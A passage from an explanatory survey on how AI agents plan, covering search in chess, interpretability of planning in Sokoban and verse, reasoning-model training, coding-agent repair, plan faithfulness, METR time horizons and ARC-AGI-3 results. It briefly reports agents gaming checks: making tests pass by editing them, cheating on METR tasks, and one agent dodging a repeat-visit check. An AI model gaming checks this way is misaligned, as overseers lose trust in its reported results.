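In *external search*, an ordinary program ran Monte Carlo tree search and called the model for every prediction, so the program needed no separate chess rules. The rating rose to 2988 with 100 simulations and to 3209 with 2,000. In *internal search*, the model wrote the whole search as text in one call. It had trained on written search trees, which follow several promising moves, rate the resulting positions and carry the ratings back to the first move. In one example, the model initially ranked a move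 that didn't win first, then found the only winning move after looking one step further.

Internal search also played better as its trees grew. We can't tell which method uses computing power more efficiently, because Schultz and colleagues measured the budget of one in model calls and the other in tokens. Internal search depended on Stockfish for the ratings in its training trees, and an agent in a new domain rarely has a comparable source of ratings.

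### Looking for plans inside a network

A network can also look ahead within its own calculations, where nobody can read the search. Ruoss and colleagues found a hint of this when they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of puzzles, while those with eight or more solved about 80%. More layers allow more successive steps of calculation, but the network may not be using them to plan.

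The clearest evidence that a network can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned only by trial and error, with no world model or search program. Its network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board and updates them three times before every move.

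They first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read one particular fact from a network's internal numbers. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the probe gives each possible answer k a score

wₖ · g

and picks the highest. One probe predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off the square, or that it never would. Another predicted from which direction the agent would step onto it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. Across the whole board, their answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

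A probe shows that a network contains information about future moves, but the network may not use that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's later outputs, but counting in twos requires no planning.

In an *intervention*, researchers change a network's internal numbers and measure the effect on its behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then replaced g with g + wₖ at selected squares to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. When they changed the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random changes. The effect on boxes was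 weaker in the first layer, where the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%.

The plans also improved when the agent had more time before acting. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. The agent's ability to solve more levels after such a pause developed together with its internal plans during training. This is good evidence of planning because the agent computed its plans gradually and then acted on them.

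In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network's weights encode how each push changes a box's position, and they extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The network also uses a form of backtracking. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few moves, so another route can replace them.

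It also covers a case that Richens and colleagues did not test, since their agents had explicit world models from the start. This agent had learned only a policy, yet it contained part of a world model. But Sokoban is unusually convenient to study, because each square has its own place in the network. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

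### Whether language models choose a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token at a time, so a model could write most of a line of verse before finding a word that rhymes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses the rhyme before writing the line. They broke down its internal activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a single concept. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

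When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed, but only if they did so at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for another word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some of its plans.

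Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. A representation of a future word counts as planning only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", for example, the noun determines whether to write "a" or "an". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model usually got "an" right, while the two smallest models in the family always wrote "a". Strengthening the features for "accountant" made "an" more likely.

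The Qwen models planned much less in verse. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models represented a rhyme in advance without choosing the rest of the line to fit it.

Other studies disagree about how common such planning is. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found signals of the coming rhyme at the line break in larger models but not in smaller ones. Models of similar size can also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that altering activity at the line break changes the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

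In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no advance plan for the rhyme in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering had almost no effect except at the last token before the rhyme. Replacing all of a model's internal activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

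Jacopin also found that even unrelated features had their greatest influence at the last token, probably because the model's output is easiest to change just before it writes. It is harder to explain an effect at the line break, several words earlier, that way. His results therefore don't refute the Claude finding, but they make it unsafe to assume that small models plan in the same way.

### How reasoning models learn to search in text

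Reasoning models can try out steps and reject them in writing, so they don't have to fit a plan into the calculation of one token. Reinforcement learning can teach this without examples of search if the problems are *checkable*, meaning that a program can test the answer. Such problems include sums, programming tasks with unit tests, and planning tasks with a validator. The checker scores each attempt 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common method weights each attempt in training by its score minus the average score for the same problem.

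If two of eight attempts at a block-stacking problem produce valid plans, the average score is 0.25. The valid attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the others −0.25, so training makes every token in the valid attempts more likely and every token in the others less likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model can sometimes solve.

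An attempt that replaces a bad move, such as putting B on C when this leaves A underneath, is more likely to reach a valid plan than one that carries on regardless. Training therefore makes such corrections more common, even though the checker doesn't reward backtracking itself. Bush and colleagues compare the plan revisions of their Sokoban agent with self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

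AlphaZero received more detailed feedback than a model trained with a checker, because its search produced a target for every position. A checker gives one score for a whole attempt, so training on a successful attempt also makes any pointless detour in it more likely. However, habits learned in text can apply outside the training domain. A model that has learned to check preconditions under one set of rules can do the same under another, while AlphaZero's chess network can't represent a Go move.

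Searching in text differs from systematic search in several ways:

| | Systematic search, such as A* | A reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | The rules determine it exactly | The model predicts it and may be wrong |
| Earlier states | The program keeps a complete list | The text contains some of them, and the model may overlook them |
| A plan exists | The program finds it, given enough time and memory | The model may stop without finding it |
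| No plan exists | The program can prove this by trying every reachable state | The model may give up or offer an invalid plan |
| A simple strategy exists | The program still searches | The model may recognise the strategy and skip the search |

Even rare errors in tracking the state can matter. Schultz and colleagues' model predicted the next chess position correctly 99.6% of the time on randomly arranged boards. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would imagine a sequence of 100 moves without a mistake only 67% of the time. Its accuracy rounded to 100% on positions from ordinary chess puzzles, so errors are most likely in the unfamiliar situations where an agent most needs to plan.

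### Whether step-by-step reasoning is short-sighted

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning has a more basic flaw. They model it as a *greedy policy*, which gives each action an immediate score û and takes the best one:

π(s) = argmaxₐ û(s, a)

In the three-block task, a policy that scores actions by the number of goals met starts by putting B on C, the same bad move that A* examined first with that heuristic. Wang and colleagues prove that for any score that prefers one action to another, there is an environment in which the preferred action leads to no reward and the other leads to an arbitrarily large one. Keeping several partial plans, known as *beam search*, doesn't solve the problem, because the right first action may score too low to be kept.

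The paper tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. "Look-ahead" in the table means trying out a few steps before choosing. FLARE, the paper's own planner, uses Monte Carlo tree search, takes one action and then searches again.

| Method | Took a tempting wrong first step | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
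| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

These results show that looking ahead helped the agents, but the proof applies only to scores that ignore later consequences. Greedy choice works well if the scores already account for those consequences, as with Ruoss and colleagues' network, which always plays its highest-rated move. A reasoning model can also write out the consequences of several actions before it scores them. A fixed amount of look-ahead can fail too in the worst case, because the decisive reward may lie one step beyond it.

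The experiments provide little evidence about newer models, because the main comparisons used two Llama models and two versions of GPT-4o, none of them reasoning models. Wang and colleagues claim that the limitation remains however a model learns to reason, including by reinforcement learning. But in the household tasks of ALFWorld, training closed nearly the whole gap between a standard agent and FLARE without a separate planner. The standard agent, which alternated thoughts and actions, succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a policy trained to think by reinforcement learning and 77.8% for FLARE.

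Gemini-3-flash also solved 76% of La Malfa and colleagues' hard Sokoban puzzles on its own, even though the puzzles contain dead ends. It may have used remembered strategies as well as search, but a model that chose each move only by how good it looked at the time would be unlikely to do so well. The general claim that models can't plan by reasoning is therefore probably false for current models.

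The warning still applies to agents that act after little thought. When Wang and colleagues forced every method to take the correct first step, the differences between the methods disappeared, and when they forced a wrong first step, every method failed. An agent that can do only a limited amount of thinking should therefore do much of it before it first takes an action that would be hard to undo.

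## Acting with tools, checking results and planning again

Most actions on a computer are easy to undo, and many give the agent information it couldn't have worked out in advance. An agent that repairs a program can run it, read the error message and decide what to do next. This makes a long initial plan less important, but the agent has to notice its mistakes and know how to respond to them.

### Repairing a failing program

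Suppose that an online shop adds up its orders with this function:

```
def total(goods, delivery, discount):
    return (goods + delivery) * (1 - discount)
```

Discounts should apply only to the goods. A customer who buys goods for £100 with a 10% discount and £5 delivery should pay £95, but the function returns £94.50. One of the program's 40 tests covers this case and fails. The agent's tools let it search the files, edit them and run the tests.

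The simplest design for such an agent is *ReAct*, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The language model writes a short thought, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. A run might go like this:

| Step | Action | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run all the tests | One fails: expected 95.00, got 94.50 | Observe |
| 2 | Open the file with `total` | The discount also reduces the delivery charge | Observe |
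| 3 | Change the formula to `goods * (1 - discount) + delivery` | The file is different | Act |
| 4 | Run all the tests | The first test passes, but a refund test now fails | Check |
| 5 | Search for other places that use the discount | The refund function has its own copy of the old formula | Replan |
| 6 | Make the refund function call `total` | The file is different | Act |
| 7 | Run all the tests | All 40 pass | Check |

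The refund test compares the refund with the price the customer paid. It passed at first because both amounts were wrong in the same way.

An agent can also write a plan before it acts, an approach called *plan-then-execute*. Here the plan might be to reproduce the failure, find the formula, correct it and run all the tests. The first four steps are the same as before. The refund test then shows that the plan was incomplete, so the agent must either add steps 5 to 7 or leave the program broken.

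A written plan reminds the agent to run all 40 tests. An agent that decides one step at a time might rerun only the test that failed, see it pass and stop at step 4. But a plan can be based on a wrong guess. If the agent assumed the missing 50 pence was a rounding error, its whole plan would be about rounding, and it would need to abandon that plan once it read the formula.

Even 40 passing tests don't prove that the program is right, because the tests cover only some of the possible orders. An agent can also make a test pass by editing the test, which is one of several ways agents work around restrictions.

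### How often to check

As with sequences imagined in a world model, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never repairs any. If it notices and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that a step does lasting harm falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × (1 − c):

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
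|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its errors can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Making a tenth as many errors in the first place would have the same effect, but adding a better check is often easier than improving the model.

How often the agent tests its work also matters. Suppose a test can detect any error but can't locate it, so the agent has to redo everything since the last test. If it tests only after all 100 steps, it succeeds 37% of the time, so it needs 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps. If it tests after every 10 steps, each block succeeds 90% of the time, and the whole task takes about 111 steps on average. More frequent tests would save little more work, and each test takes time.

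Both calculations assume that the agent can return to its last correct state. Programmers can do this easily because they keep old versions of their files, but an agent can't do it after sending an email or paying a bill.

### Two studies that supplied the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested how well language models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, a model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Because the model already had the plan and all the knowledge it needed, any errors came from execution.

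They point out that a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks that a model can complete. With independent errors, the number of steps that it completes half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes, so the errors were not independent. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by planting wrong answers in the history. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. An error left in an agent's history may cause others, which is a second reason to repair errors early.

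Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Each call to the model decided one move. The program asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the chance that voting picks the right one is

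pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a larger lead has this effect:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Success over 100 moves | Success over 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | 99% | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | Over 99.99% | 99% |

The model was right more than 99% of the time, so a lead of three was enough.

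The result shows that a process can be very reliable even when its individual steps are not, but the model did no planning. The researchers had divided the task into single moves, and every prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy that determines the next move. Voting is harder to apply to the shop's program, because two correct repairs may look different, which makes it hard to count matching answers. Voting also fails if the model usually makes the same mistake, because the wrong answer then wins.

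### Whether agents keep to their plans

An agent that writes its own plan may not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on household tasks, two sets of web tasks and repairing real programs. Each model wrote a plan, which then went into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. A program matched the agent's actions to the plan and counted the plan as followed if every step it could score happened in the stated order, even if the agent took other actions in between.

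According to the paper's summary, agents kept to the structure of their plans in only 22–45% of runs on three of the four sets of tasks. In the detailed results, however, one model, Gemma-4-26B, kept to its plan in only 12% of program repairs, while the three models did so in 42–68% of runs on the fourth set, a group of web tasks called WebArena. Agents followed longer plans less often. In household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

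These figures are imprecise because it is hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checking program's agreement with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. Departing from a plan can also be the right decision. An agent that planned to fix a rounding error, then found that the actual fault was in a formula, would count as unfaithful for dropping the remaining steps.

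Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce different kinds of plan, to test whether following the plan helps. A *fixed* plan runs to the end without changes. A *revised* plan can change after every step. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals, each handled by a separate call to the model. With *several plans*, the agent carries out several candidates and a language model picks the best result. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

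| Method | Household: DeepSeek-V4 | Household: Qwen3.6 | Household: Gemma-4 | Repair: DeepSeek-V4 | Repair: Qwen3.6 | Repair: Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 44 | 54 | 11 | 38 | 18 | 13 |
| ReAct with a plan in the prompt | 48 | 54 | 15 | 36 | 22 | 13 |
| Fixed plan | 56 | 55 | 52 | 37 | 30 | 25 |
| Revised plan | 63 | 66 | 55 | 40 | 24 | 17 |
| Hierarchical plan | 84 | 71 | 60 | 44 | 33 | 29 |
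| Several plans | 92 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 21 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. Enforcing a fixed plan helped Gemma a lot but hardly helped DeepSeek with program repair, so a stronger model may need less enforcement. Letting models revise the plan improved results in every household comparison. In program repair, it helped only DeepSeek, and the other two models did better with a fixed plan. They may have abandoned good plans because of misleading results, though the study doesn't establish this.

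The largest gain, from 48% to 92%, came partly from extra attempts. With three retries and a hierarchical plan, DeepSeek solved 96% of the household tasks. A language model's ratings of the written plans were almost unrelated to success, with correlations of at most 0.18, so a plan that reads well is weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

### Planning again after a failed check

A failed check is most useful if it changes all later plans. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) describes an agent for text environments that show it only part of the state. The agent is given the PDDL domain in advance. Before each action, it writes a new PDDL instance from what it has seen, and a classical planner finds a plan. The agent takes the first action, reads the result and repeats the process.

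Suppose that it needs a mug and doesn't know where to find one. It lists possible places and gives each a relevance score between 0 and 1, based on the task and what it remembers. The planner treats looking in a place as an action with this cost:

cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − relevance)

A cupboard with relevance 0.6 takes 1 unit of effort to check, and a bathroom drawer with relevance 0.2 takes 4, so the planner tends to try the cupboard first. If the mug isn't there, the agent records this, and the next planning problem excludes the cupboard. After fifty more steps, a language model might no longer take that search into account, but the planner can't choose the cupboard again.

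Replanning at every step is practical here because a classical planner takes little compute. When a language model does the replanning, a common compromise is to replan only when something goes wrong. The agent in *M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of milestones and gets a hint only when it makes an invalid move or becomes stuck. With the language model Qwen3-32B, it completed 52.8% of a set of PDDL tasks, while the best competing agent completed 25.6%. It also reused records of earlier tasks, so its higher score can't be attributed to the hints alone.

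Every action the agent took on the shop's program was valid, including the edit in step 3, so waiting for an invalid move would not help. Only the refund test showed that something was wrong.

### Why step-by-step feedback may not help

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model plans better when it can see the result of each action. The experiment used 102 block-stacking tasks, one model (Claude Haiku 4.5) and a limit of three minutes per task. In the direct method, the model wrote a whole plan. If a validator rejected the plan, the model started again without learning what had gone wrong. In the step-by-step method, the model took one action at a time in a simulator, saw the new state and could return to the start.

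| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, with repeated attempts | 65 (63.7%) | 45,000 |
| Step by step in a simulator | 68 (66.7%) | 255,000 |
| LAMA, a classical planner | 87 (85.3%) | None |

Three extra tasks in a single run could easily be luck. On at least four tasks, only the direct method succeeded, so on at least seven, only the step-by-step method did. The classical planner, LAMA, was well ahead of both, but the language model solved five of the 15 tasks on which LAMA ran out of time. One solution, which only the step-by-step method found, had 186 actions.

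Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the model gets. The simulator confirms that an action was legal and returns the new state, but it doesn't indicate whether the action brought the goal closer. The model has to judge that itself, and sometimes gets it wrong. On six tasks it stopped because it had concluded no plan existed, although the direct method solved four of them. But a coding agent gets compiler errors and failed tests, which often show where the fault is. In the shop example, the refund test identified a function the agent had never opened.

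This explanation is plausible but untested, since the study included no coding tasks. The direct method also had outside feedback, because the validator rejected every bad plan. When it succeeded, it typically took two attempts, so much of its performance came from guessing again. The study therefore compared two ways of using feedback.

The time limit may also have held back the step-by-step method. It took between 108 and 136 seconds to find the plan of 186 actions, and at that speed it could complete at most about 310 actions in three minutes. LAMA's shortest plans for the hardest tasks it solved averaged 375 actions. Returning to the start after a mistake would use even more time. The step-by-step method ran out of time on 28 tasks, though it isn't clear how many of these it could have solved with more time.

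Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal to each reply from the simulator. A heuristic such as FF's could supply this estimate. If success then rose sharply, the lack of an estimate would be the likely cause of the earlier failures. If a stronger model did better with the same simulator, that would suggest instead that Claude Haiku 4.5 was poor at judging its own progress.

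### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by how long their tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it:

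1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, this is two hours. Some tasks have only an estimated time.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, using a harness such as ReAct or Claude Code. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

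The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If h were 40 hours and β were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of ten hours and 99% of the time on tasks of 24 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 40 hours. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because METR wants tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. The million-move Tower of Hanoi result therefore wouldn't count as a very long horizon.

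The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year.

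The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the previous set of 228 tasks. Only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The new set has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are also estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated how much such uncertainty matters. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same.

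However, doublings may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but do beyond that. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

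### Long tasks and new tasks

A long horizon doesn't show that an agent can handle new rules. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, areas where developers also train models heavily. The tasks have clear instructions that include the goal, and a program can score them. Even if a particular task was absent from training, its programming language, tools and methods were probably familiar. Most of these tasks are therefore closer to new instances or new goals than to new domains. Conversely, a small puzzle with unfamiliar rules may take a person only a few minutes.

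Long tasks test some of the abilities an agent needs for new ones. When each repair exposes another fault, the agent can't rely on its initial plan and has to keep observing and replanning. It also has to remember what it has tried, and how well it does so depends partly on how the harness preserves its reasoning and shortens its history.

Agents do less well when no test can check their work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff found none of them useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

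Everyday work may also be harder for agents than METR's tasks. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the horizon on real work. At 80% reliability, his estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are only a rough guide because the two kinds of task differ in many ways, but unclear instructions and a lack of automatic tests are likely reasons for a gap.

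Length doesn't fully explain which of METR's own tasks an agent can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed about half the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips had caused its failures, it would have had a roughly even chance on each task of about that length, and would have solved any given task in six out of six attempts only 1.6% of the time. Retrying or voting could help with the mixed third, but the tasks it never solved required something the model lacked.

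## Working out unknown rules and an unstated goal

At the fourth level of novelty, the agent knows neither the rules nor the goal, unlike in METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions. The best-known test at this level is *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

### How the games work

The test contains 135 games, of which 25 are public. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Each game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

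Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic rules, and later levels combine them with new ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, motion and things that pursue goals. They also required every game to be new, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

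An AI player learns from its instructions only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply. ARC Prize divides what it must then do into four parts, which the public game ls20 illustrates. The player moves a small square through a maze and carries a symbol:

- *Exploration* means trying actions to get information, such as pressing a key to see what moves.
- *Modelling* means turning observations into rules, for instance that stepping on a plus sign turns the symbol.
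- *Goal-setting* means working out what to aim for, which here is to bring the symbol to a box that shows the same symbol.
- *Planning and execution* means finding a route that does this before the player's energy runs out, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

### How ARC Prize scores an agent

ARC Prize tested the games on more than 450 members of the public, with about ten people trying most games. It kept a game only if at least two people independently completed every level on their first attempt. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, h is the higher of the two middle values.

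The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If the agent completes a level in a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Only actions in the game are counted, not thinking or running code. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, so level 1 has weight 1 and level 2 has weight 2. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. An agent that completes only the first four of five levels therefore scores at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it takes.

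The scoring rules have changed since the launch. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline moved from the second-best person to the median, and the cap on a level's score rose from 1 to 1.15. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded luck, and that one slow level could keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%.

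The paper is inconsistent about the new cap. Its text limits a level score to 115%, but its formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring, which allows 132%. The current documentation from ARC Prize agrees with the text. With a human baseline of 10 actions, the two versions give these scores:

| Agent's actions | Documentation | Paper's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 115% | 132% |
| 9 | 115% | 123% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
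| 12 | 69% | 69% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |

The difference matters only when an agent's fast levels make up for a slow one. If an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can still score 100% for the game while taking more actions than the baseline on the last level: about 20% more under the documented rule, and 68% more under the paper's formula.

A score of 100% is also better than what most people achieve. In ARC Prize's table for the public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. In *momom2's shortform*, the online commenter momom2 complains that the design guarantees a high human score, since the baseline comes only from people who succeeded. This is a fair criticism of the claim that humans score 100%, but participants had about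 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they solved, so some may have given up on hard games they could have finished. momom2 also exaggerates in calling the score close to a binary test of matching the best human, because the baseline is a median and an agent that takes 20% more actions still earns 69%.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on games that were not public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common failures in 160 recordings of the two models playing public games. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution, and people then checked the findings.

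The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out the rule behind it. In the game cd82, Opus noticed by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then pour, which would have reproduced the picture in the corner.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball, and wasted actions testing Breakout's rules.

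Finally, a model could complete a level without a correct explanation of why its actions worked. In ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions on the assumption that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never completed the level. It scored 2.04% on the game, because the first of seven levels counts for only 1/28 of the total.

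In the game ar25, an agent can make a correct discovery and still gain nothing from it. The player moves pieces and mirrors so that the reflections match a target.

| Stage | What Opus 4.7 did |
|---|---|
| Level 1, step 4 | Correctly described how a piece and its reflection move together |
| End of level 1 | Completed the level |
| Level 2, step 227 | Discovered that the mirror itself could move, which was the new rule |
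| Rest of level 2 | Invented rules about punching holes and flipping shapes, and never finished |

Opus described the main rule of level 1 after four steps, but scored 0.15% on this game. Level 1 carries 1/36 of the weight across the eight levels, so the score implies that Opus took more than four times as many actions as the human baseline on that level. GPT-5.5 also noticed the reflections, but kept switching to other explanations, including Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

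Opus therefore tended to act on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 tended to keep looking for new ones when it already had a good one. Newer models have largely overcome these problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between turns, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Deciding what to try

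The simplest way to explore is to keep a map of everything seen so far. In *graph-based exploration*, each distinct state is a point, and each action the agent has tried is an arrow from one point to another. When the agent has tried every action in its current state, it follows known arrows to a state with an untried action. This requires no information about what the objects are or what the goal is.

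This works in small games, and ARC Prize used such graphs to check that levels weren't too easy to complete by chance. In the graph for the first level of ls20, random play wins with probability 1 in 355. In a 2025 preview competition, an agent that built a graph of frames came second with a score of 6.71%. The winner scored 12.58% using a network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen.

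Both methods rely on finding a solution by chance, which soon takes too many actions. A click can land on any of 4,096 cells, so trying every click in a single state takes 4,096 actions. A counter on the screen can also make every state look new, even when nothing else has changed. The agent therefore has to ignore counters when it compares states, but it can't know in advance which parts of the screen are counters.

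Preventing an agent from repeating itself isn't enough either. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes an agent that often returned to states it had already visited. A check would have flagged 2,331 of its 9,913 recorded actions as repeat visits. When the check interrupted the agent during play, the agent completed only 52 of 97 levels, up from 50. It responded by making more single moves, which avoided the interruptions.

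An experiment is more useful if its result would rule out an explanation. If the agent can't tell whether a plus sign rotates the symbol or changes its colour, it can find out by stepping on the plus sign but not by walking along an empty corridor. Some experiments require planning because the agent must first reach a state where its explanations predict different results.

Too many experiments lower the agent's score, and acting too soon can lower it just as much. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and the shortest route takes 12. If the agent uses eight actions on experiments before taking that route, it still scores 100%, but if it uses 28, it scores only 25%. If it instead carries out a useless 30-move plan first, it scores 23%.

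### Writing the rules as a program

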